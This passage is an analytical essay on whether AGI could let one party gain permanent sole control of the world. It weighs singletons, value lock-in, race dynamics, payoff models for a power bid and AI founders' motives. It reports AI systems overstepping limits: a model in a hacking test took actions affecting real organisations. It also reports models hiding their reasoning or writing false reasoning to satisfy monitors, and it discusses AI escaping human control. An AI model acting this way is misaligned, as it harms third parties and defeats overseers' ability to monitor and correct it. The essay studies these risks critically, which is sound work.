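AGI would not by itself remove the last limit, foreign rivals, whose restraining effect Bostrom also described. Caplan stresses their effect on party elites, who were the most likely to travel and who lost faith in their own system when they saw that people abroad were richer and happier. A regime that shut its borders fell behind. For a tyrant, Caplan's solution to this dilemma is a world government, which could stagnate safely. To escape this limit, a ruler would need a singleton, or at least neighbours as miserable and stagnant as his own people.

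Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for another thousand. His estimate was 25% if the number of countries fell to one, and 0.1% if it did not fall. These are guesses, as he says, but the 250-fold difference shows how heavily his fear depends on political unification. He did not expect AI to bring about unification by force. When Bostrom suggested that a breakthrough might let one country subdue the rest, Caplan replied that modern communications made it highly implausible that anyone could keep it to themselves for long enough.

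### Lasting a little longer each time

A would-be controller could achieve lock-in even if he lacked some of this technology when he took power. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can count on staying in power for only ten years. They use that time to secure another twenty years, then use those to secure forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The idea is stronger than it first appears. Suppose that the leaders run a 5% risk of losing power at every stage, that the first stage lasts ten years, and that each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before. They would have a 60% chance of surviving ten stages, which would take more than 10,000 years, and about a 42% chance of surviving seventeen, which would take more than a million. The difficulty is in doubling the length of each stage without raising the risk. A dynasty that ran the same 5%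 risk every ten years would have less than a 1% chance of lasting even a thousand years, and nothing in history suggests that rulers get steadily better at surviving. MacAskill's leaders can do so only if each period of rule gives them better tools for the next.

### Would it really last?

Robin Hanson doubts that living forever would keep anyone's values fixed. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that cities, clubs and nations can outlive their members and still change their values. He also cites the decay of software, but that example may support the opposite view. A stored program stays the same until people rewrite it, which they do because the machines and tasks around it have changed. An institution that controlled the whole world could slow or stop those changes. Hanson's objection is therefore much more serious for a founder who wants a permanent order that allows continued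 learning and growth than for one who accepts stagnation.

Everyone who thinks for long enough may also come to agree about what is good. If so, it would hardly matter whose values an institution started with, because honest reflection would lead it to the same conclusions. Finnveden and his co-authors accept that this would defeat part of their claim, since an institution that took philosophy seriously could no longer be locked into just any values. But an institution that refused to reflect could still keep the values it began with, and the rulers with the worst values might have the most reason to refuse.

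A ruler might also be unwilling to bind himself, since he may reasonably expect to learn things, and it would be odd to build a machine that ignored his later orders. He could still lock in his values by staying in power and never changing his mind very much. MacAskill asks why someone who had held power for a short time would not want it for a little longer, since power helps to protect whatever he values and giving it up might let fascists take power. A few people might even want to be bound, like the zealot MacAskill imagines, who alters his own mind so that he can never doubt his religion. But a ruler who keeps the option to change may one day use it, so supremacy does not guarantee lock-in.

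Holden Karnofsky believes lock-in is a real possibility, but he lists it among the weakest points of his argument, made in a series of essays, that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his earlier treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says that most of his argument would survive without it. He agrees that technology could remove ageing, the turnover of generations, natural shocks and the difficulty of controlling a large society. He also thinks lock-in becomes more likely over time, because an open society keeps getting chances to become a closed one, while a few years under a government bent on lock-in might make the change permanent.

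His doubt is about competition between societies. Better technology helps governments control their own populations, but it also gives their rivals better weapons. If the rivalry never ended, competition would determine which values lasted, as Hanson had argued, and a ruler who wanted to survive might have to give up his own values.

Karnofsky sees three ways the rivalry might stop. The great powers could divide the galaxy by treaty, or settlements in space could prove too hard to attack. In either case, several rulers might fix the values of their own territories, but none would control the whole world. One ruler could gain sole control only in the third way, by turning a lead of a few months in AI into the equivalent of several centuries of progress and using it before anyone catches up. Caplan thought nobody could hold that kind of monopoly for long enough.

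## The argument from warning to ambition

Bostrom, MacAskill and Karnofsky describe things that could happen. A would-be controller needs a reason to make them happen, and he could build one out of their work in five steps:

1. AGI could let one agency control world affairs.
2. That agency could make its control, and the values it serves, last.
3. People could direct the AGI that confers this control.
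4. My side could be those people.
5. The result would be better than a world of many independent powers.

So my side should seek control.

Premise 1 is that a singleton could form, and premise 2 is that value lock-in could follow. Scholars dispute both premises, and the rest of the argument matters only if both are true.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because four of them are only claims about what could happen. Suppose a founder thinks each of those four steps has a 70% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones do. That gives him about a 24% chance of gaining lasting control. In the other 76% of cases, he may have provoked a war, spurred on a rival who beats him, or built a machine that nobody controls. The good he expects from winning would have to outweigh the risk of these outcomes.

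A minister or founder would find premise 5 awkward to defend in public. The defensive argument replaces it with the premise that someone worse will otherwise gain sole control. People who argue this way need only show that their rule would be better than their rival's, which may be very easy. They also assume, usually without saying so, that somebody will gain sole control whatever their side does. If power could stay divided among several parties, keeping it divided would also stop the worse party from taking sole control.

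In an essay against AI safety regulation, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the defensive argument that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance" and the West does not. The quoted passage does not include the possibility that nobody dominates. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, an essay critical of such talk, describes American laboratories and the Trump administration as appealing to both promise and fear in their case for racing. They claim that victory would bring unparalleled American dominance and that defeat would give Beijing control of the world order.

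A milder version of the argument supports building AI without seeking sole control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In the same essay, he calls for companies to slow down.

### What each warning concedes

A warning about lost pluralism and a warning that AI itself will take over accept different parts of the argument.

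| Premise | Warning about lost pluralism | Warning that AI will take over |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One agency could control world affairs | Accepts | Accepts, but expects the agency to be the AI |
| 2. Its control and values could last | Accepts | Usually accepts |
| 3. People could direct the AGI | Accepts | Denies |
| 4. My side could be those people | Leaves open | Irrelevant if premise 3 is false |
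| 5. The result would be better than a plural world | Denies | Irrelevant if premise 3 is false |

A writer who fears the loss of pluralism has to argue for premises 1 to 3 to persuade readers that the danger is real. Bostrom did so in 2002 when he imagined a small group choosing the goals of the first superintelligence. An ambitious reader who is convinced needs only two more premises, that his side could win and that its victory would be good. Both are about himself, and he probably believed them already. The writer denies that the victory would be good, but he is writing about rulers in general, so the reader can accept the general claim and still consider himself an exception.

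A warning that AI will take over gives much less support to the same reader's ambition, because if nobody can direct a superintelligence, the position he wants does not exist. He can still argue that other people would lose control through carelessness, so someone careful should build it first. This is the defensive argument again, with reckless rivals instead of wicked ones.

### Whether people could direct it

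The most radical challenge to the would-be controller is therefore the challenge to premise 3. Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, argues that on the present course nobody will control a superintelligence, not even whoever builds it. He defines control as people's ability to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Anthony Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely.

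Aguirre thinks people would lose these powers partly because control is a contest, and a superintelligence would be faster and better at strategy than they are. His argument also applies to a machine that isn't hostile. He compares its owner to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of his company's speed, so that a year of business feels like a week. However loyal his staff were, he would learn of most decisions long after they had acted on them, and competition would push him to delegate still more. So a would-be controller could solve alignment and still direct very little. Aguirre concludes that AI will increasingly "absorb power" instead of granting it, and that its first builder would not control it "for long if at all".

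In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) draw on the study of international relations to raise a similar worry, that a superintelligence that escaped control might itself come to rule a world that now has no ruler. Bauschard makes the point in *The Race to What?* (2026) by asking Amodei why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to make factories, alliances and every other source of national strength irrelevant.

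Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go furthest in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean "anyone" literally, applying their prediction to "any company or group, anywhere on the planet", in a passage that Ethics Unwrapped's *If Someone Builds It, Will We All Die?* quotes. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they regard losing control as the default result of building superhuman AI. If they are right, the outcome is the same whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds it first.

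However, their prediction covers only superintelligence built with something like current techniques, so a reader can hope to find better ones. Kraus (2025) reviews the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and finds its case unproven.

### The evidence of 2026

Developers have had some practice at controlling capable systems, with discouraging results. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute set Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model had internet access and was running without its usual cyber safeguards, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would see such behaviour.

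The cause matters more for premise 3. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and three other incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Someone who wants to control AGI might welcome a model that will do anything to finish a task, but such a model could also ignore the limits they set for it.

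In August, Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that argument for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

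This is worse news for a would-be controller than for an ordinary user, because the controller needs a model far more capable than any current one and so cannot take comfort from a model's limited abilities. Those limits may not last long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

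Anthropic and OpenAI also have much stronger models that they have not released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that these had proved "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests". Some of her more than two dozen sources said that the most advanced models hide their reasoning, or write a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Insiders disagree about whether anyone can fix this, and some want the companies to stop training new models. Her sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot repeat the tests, but neither company said in response that the problem was solved. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead".

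Someone who wanted to control an AGI might not know whether he had succeeded. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Someone who planned to take over the world with an AI might therefore not find out whether it was loyal until he had given it enough power to disobey him.

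### The reply that control may improve

None of this proves premise 3 false, since present failures may be the ordinary faults of a young technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that whether developers lose control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In his September essay he estimated that even an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical capability levels, could greatly reduce the risk. Aguirre concedes that a technical path to a controlled superintelligence might exist. Developers would have to verify their systems mathematically and expand their abilities gradually, which he says would require a near-complete reversal of current practice.

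Amodei's reply is reasonable, and it should stop anyone from treating loss of control as certain. But it helps a would-be controller only if he has time. The longer he spends making his AI obey him, the more likely a rival is to overtake him, so whatever he does to make premise 3 true makes premise 4 less likely. A developer who shares Amodei's hopes can try to solve this problem by getting everyone to slow down together, as Amodei proposes, but someone who wants to finish alone cannot rely on that.

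Someone who wanted to seize power with a superintelligence would also need it to obey illegal orders. *The Manhattan Trap* compares a well-designed superintelligence to a soldier who refuses such orders, because it would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. If developers learn to build AI like that, they will have solved a large part of the control problem for humanity, but the AI will be useless for seizing power.

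### Whose side would win

"My side" in premise 4 could mean a country, a company or one person. A bid for sole control would probably need a state's money, power stations and armed forces, so premise 4 is most plausible when the side is a whole country. But a country has no single set of values to lock in. Premise 5 is most convincing, at least to the person asserting it, when the side is small enough to agree on what a better world would be. Someone who means their country in premise 4 and their own circle in premise 5 is using "my side" to refer to two different groups.

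Victory would also start a contest for power within the winning side. If the United States won, some company, project leader or group of security officials would control the system itself. Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that this group would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as over foreigners. A successful coup would become far more likely, and even without one, democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people.

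*Who Can Say No?* (2026) distinguishes technical control, which exists if someone can monitor and stop an AI system, from institutional control, which exists if identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. A company can have the first without the second. To rule through an AI, a founder would need a machine that obeys orders and an organisation that lets him give them. His engineers, directors, investors and government might all oppose him. In 2017, before anyone had anything close to AGI, OpenAI's founders were already quarrelling over who should control the company.

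Premise 4 is therefore false for most members of the winning side. An engineer who works nights so that his country or company will build AGI first is probably helping to decide who will rule him.

### Whether the result would be better

Suppose one person does end up in charge. Premise 5 is that the world would be better for it, and to believe this he has to trust his own moral views a great deal. Philosophers use the term "moral uncertainty" for doubt about which moral views are correct. If he is 80% sure that his views are right, he should see a 20% chance that they are wrong. That risk is bearable in an ordinary politician, because his successors can undo his mistakes. Once he has locked his views in, however, there is a 20% chance that a mistake will guide the future indefinitely. For example, a well-meaning ruler in the seventeenth century might have locked in slavery.

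He could respond by promising to keep moral questions open. That aim is much more defensible, but a plural world already keeps those questions open without requiring anyone to trust him.

Another weakness of premise 5 is that every rival can assert it. If five contenders each believe that their own rule would be better than a plural world and that rule by any of the others would be worse, at most one of them can be right, so at least four of the five are wrong.

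Rivals who make the same claim need not have equally good grounds for it. An elected government with independent courts has a better record than a police state, and advocates of an American victory appeal to that record. But courts, elections and a free press produced much of it by restraining the people in office. Katzke and Futerman doubt that these institutions could restrain whoever controlled a superintelligence, especially one built quickly, in secret and without public debate. Premise 5 requires a forecast of how a democracy's leaders would behave without such restraints, but their good record is evidence of how they behave under them.

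### Why every rival would bid

The defensive argument avoids some of these objections because its supporters can admit moral uncertainty and say they would still prefer their own mistakes to a tyrant's.

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander questions how much worse the rival would be. He thinks Xi Jinping put Uighurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler with the powers a runaway advance in AI would bring. Alexander still thinks that if countries won't cooperate, the next best outcome is for the good side to win. His point about fear is reasonable but incomplete. Some rulers have killed to remake society, not just to stay in power, and a ruler who doesn't need to fear his subjects also has less reason to please them.

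A larger problem is that the defensive argument works equally well for everybody. If Washington believes that Beijing would misuse sole control, it has a reason to seek that control first. Beijing can believe the same of Washington, and two laboratories can believe it of each other. Each bid for control then confirms what the others feared. They can end up in a contest that none of them wanted, even if all of them began with purely defensive motives.

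Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* with two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and vary how bad each state thinks losing control would be, how far ahead one of them is, and how much the winner gains. When the two are almost level and fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe, the only stable outcome is that both race, even if both expect the race to end in ruin. If the leader fears catastrophe enough to pause, the state behind may still race in the hope of overtaking it. If both fear catastrophe enough, each does better to pause whatever the other does.

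In this model, a state's choice depends on whether it believes premise 3, that the winner will control the machine. The defensive argument is strongest for a state that is confident of this, because a rival's victory is the main danger only if the rival would control the machine. Each report that developers cannot control their own models should make a state less eager to compete.

His fear may also be premature. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they warned the United States against provoking China. Anyone who argues that someone worse will otherwise get superintelligence should therefore be able to name that rival and show that the rival is trying to get it.

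### A race that defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman wrote *The Manhattan Trap* in late 2024 in reply to people who wanted an American crash programme for superintelligence. They argue that anyone who accepts the two assumptions behind such a programme should expect a race to be disastrous. The assumptions, which they do not dispute, are that superintelligence would give its first holder a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

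If superintelligence could neutralise a nuclear deterrent, a rational rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The United States could avoid much of this risk if the rival did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be little need to race. It could try to hide the project, which would be very hard at that scale. Or the rival might not attack because it expected to win, in which case the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety. Spies would also make a lead hard to keep. China would keep pace if it could steal the research, and would have more reason to attack if it could not.

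A state that got past this danger would then have to control what it had built. Only a very sudden leap in ability would put one state decisively ahead, and such a leap would also leave researchers the least time to adapt their methods of control. A machine able to defeat every army could also defeat its owner's. Even if the state kept control, it would face the danger of a coup or despotism at home.

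For these reasons Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other will, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Even imperfect inspections could give it that much confidence.

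They admit that a frightened state could still race. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It will choose the 10% risk. But this calculation leaves out war and coups. If building the superintelligence also carried more than about an 11% chance of an equally terrible war, holding back would be safer. Holding back would also be safer if a treaty cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to below 10%.

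A supporter of racing might object that China would never bomb American data centres, because the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might gamble on a limited attack or a cyberattack, and nobody can be sure who is right. The supporter might also say that a large lead would make the project safer. Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that only a healthy lead for democratic allies would leave a margin for error when superintelligence arrives. That is a good reason to prefer a large lead to a small one, but the larger the lead, the more a rival has to fear from waiting. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore depends on China falling well behind without taking drastic action in response.

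His best objection is probably to the treaty. Katzke and Futerman expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project apart from civilian AI, because it would need enormous data centres and would not yet be part of the ordinary economy. They concede that this would become harder if developers could train across many sites or with much less computing power. It is already harder than they suggest, because the companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to the public and use AI to build the next ones. An inspector could count the chips in a data centre and still not know whether the company was developing a product or trying to gain supremacy.

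He could also stop assuming that superintelligence would be decisive. That would greatly weaken Katzke and Futerman's criticism, but also his reason for racing.

A would-be controller has a simpler answer: he wants more than survival. Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek safety and don't wish to dominate, because advocates of an American project describe their own motives this way. A state that races alone therefore gets only 2 points in their example. If it valued supremacy at 12, it would do better to race whatever its rival did, and an inspector's proof that the rival had stopped would not be enough to change its mind.

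## What sole control would be worth to its holder

How much someone would value sole control of AGI depends on what they want it for and what they could have without it. AGI could make the world so rich that even a small share would exceed any fortune in history. Anyone considering a risky bid for sole control therefore has to compare it with a fairly safe claim to a share of that wealth.

### A bid or a share

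Suppose he bids for sole control and succeeds with probability p. If he fails, he gets nothing. If he holds back, he gets a share s of the world's future resources, unless a rival takes sole control and shuts everyone else out, which happens with probability q. Let U(x) be the value he puts on having a fraction x of everything, with U(0) = 0. On average, the bid is worth p·U(1) and restraint is worth (1 − q)·U(s), so he does better to bid when

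p·U(1) > (1 − q)·U(s).

This illustration uses p = 0.3 and s = 0.01. Both values are generous, since few people could hope for a 30% chance of ruling the world, and 1% of everything is about 80 million times one person's equal share.

If he values resources in proportion to their quantity, then U(x) = x, so the bid is worth 0.3 and restraint is worth at most 0.01. He should bid even if no rival threatens him, and even if his chance of success is only 2%.

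Now suppose that a small share nearly satisfies him. One formula for this is U(x) = x/(x + 0.0001), which makes him half satisfied with a ten-thousandth of everything and about 99% satisfied with a hundredth. The bid is still worth 0.3, but restraint is worth 0.99 if no rival shuts him out. He should bid only if q is more than about 0.70.

| Chance that a rival shuts him out | Value of the bid | Value of restraint if he values resources in proportion | Value of restraint if a small share nearly satisfies him |
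|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.002 | 0.20 |

Someone so easily satisfied has very little to gain from sole control, which would add only about 1% to the value he gets from a secure share. He would have good reason to seek it only if he feared that a rival would lock him out. The defensive argument, that someone worse will otherwise take control, is therefore likely to appeal to him.

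Even then, the prospect of a rival's victory may not justify the bid. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that in a sufficiently rich world a little generosity would go a long way. It might hardly matter whether an immensely rich state gave away 0.1% of its income or 10%. If a victorious rival left the bidder a ten-thousandth of everything, he would be half satisfied, which is better than a 30% chance of ruling. The bid therefore makes sense only if he believes that the rival would leave him practically nothing, or harm him.

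### Comfort and ideals

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls preferences "resource-satiable" if limited resources can satisfy them. He observes that the visible universe, if it is as empty as it looks, contains more than one galaxy for each person alive. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. Bostrom and colleagues think most people feel the same way about power, and would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives.

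The desire for personal comfort can be satisfied, because nobody can live in a million houses. But some selfish wants may be harder to satisfy. Bostrom notes that a billionaire today does not live a thousand times longer than a millionaire, but might if both were digital minds and could buy computing time. Even so, Bostrom expects most people to prefer an extra 2,000 years for certain to a one-in-ten chance of an extra 30,000, although the gamble offers 3,000 on average.

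MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are less sure that wealth will satisfy people. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they imagine someone who wants thousands of blissful copies of himself, or who collects galaxies for their own sake. They also estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth could earn. This is weak evidence of selfishness, since a billionaire may be saving his money to give away later, but it does suggest that people keep accumulating wealth long after they have enough to be comfortable.

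Pursuing an ideal can take far more resources than living comfortably. A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible can use a billion galaxies to create a billion times as many happy lives as one galaxy would hold. *Superintelligence 25*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, adds that the demand for resources can be this large even if each individual needs little, because someone with such values would keep creating more individuals.

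Other ideals need very little. Someone who wants his own community to live by its religion for ever could be content with a valley. But someone who wants nobody anywhere to practise a different religion has the strongest reason of all to want sole control. Even 99% of the universe may not satisfy him, because people in the remaining 1% could still do what he abhors.

High-minded motives therefore don't guarantee restraint. A tycoon who wants palaces will probably settle for a share, but a reformer who wants to fill the universe with happy minds would see getting only 1% of it as losing the other 99%. In 2019, Sam Altman of OpenAI speculated about capturing all future value in the universe, an amount that only someone with vast ideals or vast personal wants could use.

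Developers may be able to give an AI satiable wants even if they can't give them to its owner. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes an AI character with such wants. At its default setting, a gain of $500 would give the AI more than 99% of the satisfaction it could get from any sum. But it is risk-averse only with its own resources, and follows the user's attitude to risk when handling the user's. Such an AI would have less reason to seize power for itself, but its contentment would not stop it from helping an insatiable owner do so.

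### Drexler's argument for sharing

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2018) argues that the prospect of enormous wealth should make rivals less greedy. He calls a future in which all parties gain a great deal "Paretotopia", from "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources can gain only at each other's expense. If the stock grows by half, one party can still leave the other poorer than before by taking 90% of the new total. Drexler asks what they should do if they expect a thousandfold increase.

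Drexler measures value by the logarithm of resources, so every doubling counts equally. Suppose two parties start with equal resources and the total grows 1,000-fold. An even split gives each party 1,000 times what it began with, while a party that takes 90% has 1,800 times as much. On Drexler's scale, the larger share brings only about a 9% greater gain in value. If trying to take 90% carried more than about an 8% chance of leaving the greedy party no richer than it began, that party would do better to share. If the total grew by only 50%, taking 90% would bring almost two and a half times the gain in value of an even split.

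The argument works only if the parties make one decision about the whole expansion, a condition that a later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, makes explicit. This condition is hard to meet because companies and states mostly compete over the next model or the next year's budget, and each step may look more like the 50% case. Drexler wanted people to work out agreements in advance, so governments would have them ready when the coming abundance became obvious.

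His argument also assumes that the parties' values are roughly logarithmic. To the utilitarian who wants to fill the universe, 1,800 is 80% better than 1,000, so an 8% risk would not deter him.

### What an idealist could get by agreement

Such a person may still do better not to seek sole control if other people are easier to satisfy than he is. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want a pleasant, fairly conventional society and a minority want the greatest possible total happiness. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

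In the comparison above, a deal like this increases s. If a bid for sole control has a 30% chance of success, someone who values resources in proportion to their amount should prefer any secure share above 30%. If an agreement would give him 90%, he should bid only if there were more than a two-in-three chance of a rival shutting him out.

Agreement is harder between people who want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Two people who each want to fill the universe with worship of a different god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Forethought's essay also raises the danger of threats. If only one party cares about animals, the other can demand resources by threatening to mistreat animals. On moral views that give great weight to suffering, even a small risk that someone carries out such threats could cancel much of the benefit of sharing. MacAskill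 and Moorhouse say they have not studied this problem closely, but an idealist who takes it seriously has another reason to want nobody else in power.

The two authors also point out that bargaining before people become rich could have quite different results from bargaining afterwards. As people grow richer, they shift their spending towards whichever wants are slowest to be satisfied, so someone who would settle for comfort today may want galaxies once they are comfortable.

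They also think that someone who expects nobody else to come to share his values should usually not just seek power for himself. A person with a billionth of the world's power might increase it a hundredfold through a lifetime of successful effort. By his own values, that would improve the future by about a millionth as much as having all the power would. They think he could do more good by acting as though people's moral views might converge and helping humanity to survive and flourish.

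This advice is persuasive for almost everyone, but they make an exception for anyone who can enormously multiply his personal power. A founder with a real chance of controlling the first superintelligence would fall under that exception. If he doubts that other people's values will ever converge with his, he has little reason, by this calculation, to hold back.

### What permanence adds

Value lock-in offers the holder permanent rule, and how much that adds depends on his patience. If each year of rule is worth 3% less to him than the year before, the first 50 years account for about 78% of the value of ruling forever, and the first 100 for about 95%. Replacing a 50-year reign with a permanent one would then increase its value by about 28%, which is worth as much to him as raising his chance of success from 30% to about 38%.

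The result depends heavily on the discount rate. If each year counts only 0.1% less than the one before, the first 50 years hold about 5% of the total value. If every year of a million-year reign counts equally, the first 50 hold 0.005%.

These figures assume that every year of rule is equally valuable before discounting. If the ruler's domain became 2% more valuable to him each year, the first 50 years would account for about 41% of the total value at the 3% discount rate. No domain could keep growing that fast forever, though, because ships could not reach new stars faster than light.

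Permanence therefore appeals mainly to people who care about the far future, such as someone with a religion or a political ideal to preserve. It may also appeal to people who expect to be alive then. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who expect superintelligence to bring extreme life extension may become more patient even before it arrives, because they hope to enjoy the distant benefits themselves. A selfish founder who expects a normal lifespan gains little from control that outlasts him, but he may value it if he expects to live for centuries.

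An impatient ruler could still cause lock-in without valuing it. The surveillance and loyal machines that would protect him for the next 50 years might also keep his institutions going after he stopped caring about them.

### Rank, revenge, punishment and trust

For anyone who cares about status, the value of a share depends on what other people have, which the reasoning so far ignores. Bostrom points out that no amount of resources can satisfy several people who each want to be the richest in the world. Drexler thinks abundance could at least preserve everyone's rank, with billionaires building starships while the poorest people have orbital spacecraft. Keeping their rank would satisfy billionaires who want to stay ahead of the poor, but it wouldn't help one who wants to overtake another. The later *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* concedes that the value people place on power over others remains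 a problem.

A person who wants revenge may even prefer a smaller share if his enemy gets nothing. The wealth that sharing would bring makes restraint attractive to other people, but he could find restraint intolerable because it would make his enemy rich as well as him.

Fear of punishment makes a bid for power less attractive, because a failed usurper might go to prison or die, which is worse than getting nothing. If punishment is d times as bad as ruling is good, the bid is worth 0.3 − 0.7d. The easily satisfied man who faces an 80% risk of being shut out would otherwise bid, but a d of about 0.15 is enough to deter him. To deter someone who values resources in proportion to their quantity and faces no rival, d must exceed about 0.41. Ordinary punishments would deter an idealist least, since he may think his own imprisonment trivial beside the fate of the universe. Some people think seizing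 power is wrong and would not do it at any odds, so a comparison of payoffs does not describe how they decide.

Restraint is also worthwhile only if the people who end up strongest keep their promises. Suppose the easily satisfied man sees a 10% chance that a rival will shut everyone out. He should still bid if he thinks he has less than about a 34% chance of receiving his promised share in the remaining cases. Bostrom recalls that in 1986 Ronald Reagan offered to share his planned missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, because the Americans would not even share their milking machinery.

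One proposal in *How to Make the Future Better* is that the United States find ways to commit credibly to sharing the benefits of AI. Forethought's essay suggests that superintelligence could eventually make contracts unbreakable. But anyone tempted to bid for sole control would have to decide before superintelligence was built whether to trust the others.

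## How founders of AI companies have used the ideas

Several founders of today's leading AI companies chose to build AGI themselves rather than trust one another to do it. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby describes this pattern in Mounk's interview *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*. The two scientific founders of DeepMind met at a lecture on safety. Elon Musk and Sam Altman planned OpenAI as a more responsible alternative to DeepMind, and people who thought OpenAI wasn't safe enough left it to start Anthropic. The founders meant their laboratories as safeguards against one another, but each new laboratory also gave the others another competitor to fear.

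The evidence of what these founders wanted is uneven. Their private emails, many of which became public through a lawsuit, were written at the time, often to win an argument. They testified in court years later, under oath but with billions of dollars at stake. The main source for DeepMind is a biographer. This evidence shows whether a founder described sole control of AGI as a danger, an aim, or something to deny a rival, but it cannot settle what he secretly wanted.

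### Hassabis's single project

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. According to Mallaby's biography of him, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Hassabis shared the assumption that a "singleton" scenario "provided the best shot at safe AI" (quoted in *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the biography). Hassabis imagined bringing elite scientists to a secluded research centre to concentrate on creating a safe superintelligence. He identifies with Ender Wiggin, the boy commander of a science-fiction novel, and Mallaby compares the centre to Wiggin's hidden space station and to the Manhattan Project's secret camp in New Mexico.

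Mallaby uses "singleton" to mean a project without competitors, not a world order in Bostrom's sense, since Hassabis's scientists would not have governed anyone. A single project is attractive because its team can test each system for as long as it likes without worrying that being careful will lose it the lead. On Mallaby's account, Hassabis wanted a single project as a means to safe AI.

Such a project could still have led to a singleton of Bostrom's kind, and after Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Google would probably have controlled it. Hassabis saw the problem and wanted Google to accept an independent board with the final say over the release of AI. Mallaby told Mounk that Google agreed at first and the board met once, in 2015. DeepMind and Google then negotiated in secret for three years over how to govern AI inside a profit-making company. The talks, which Mallaby reconstructed from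 leaked documents, failed because Google would not give outsiders a say over its technology.

Musk chaired the board's only meeting, at SpaceX, and by the end of the year he had helped found OpenAI. Mallaby writes that to believers in the singleton vision, OpenAI's founding "represented the Fall". Hassabis was also angry because he had invited Musk in good faith and thought that Musk had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used them against it.

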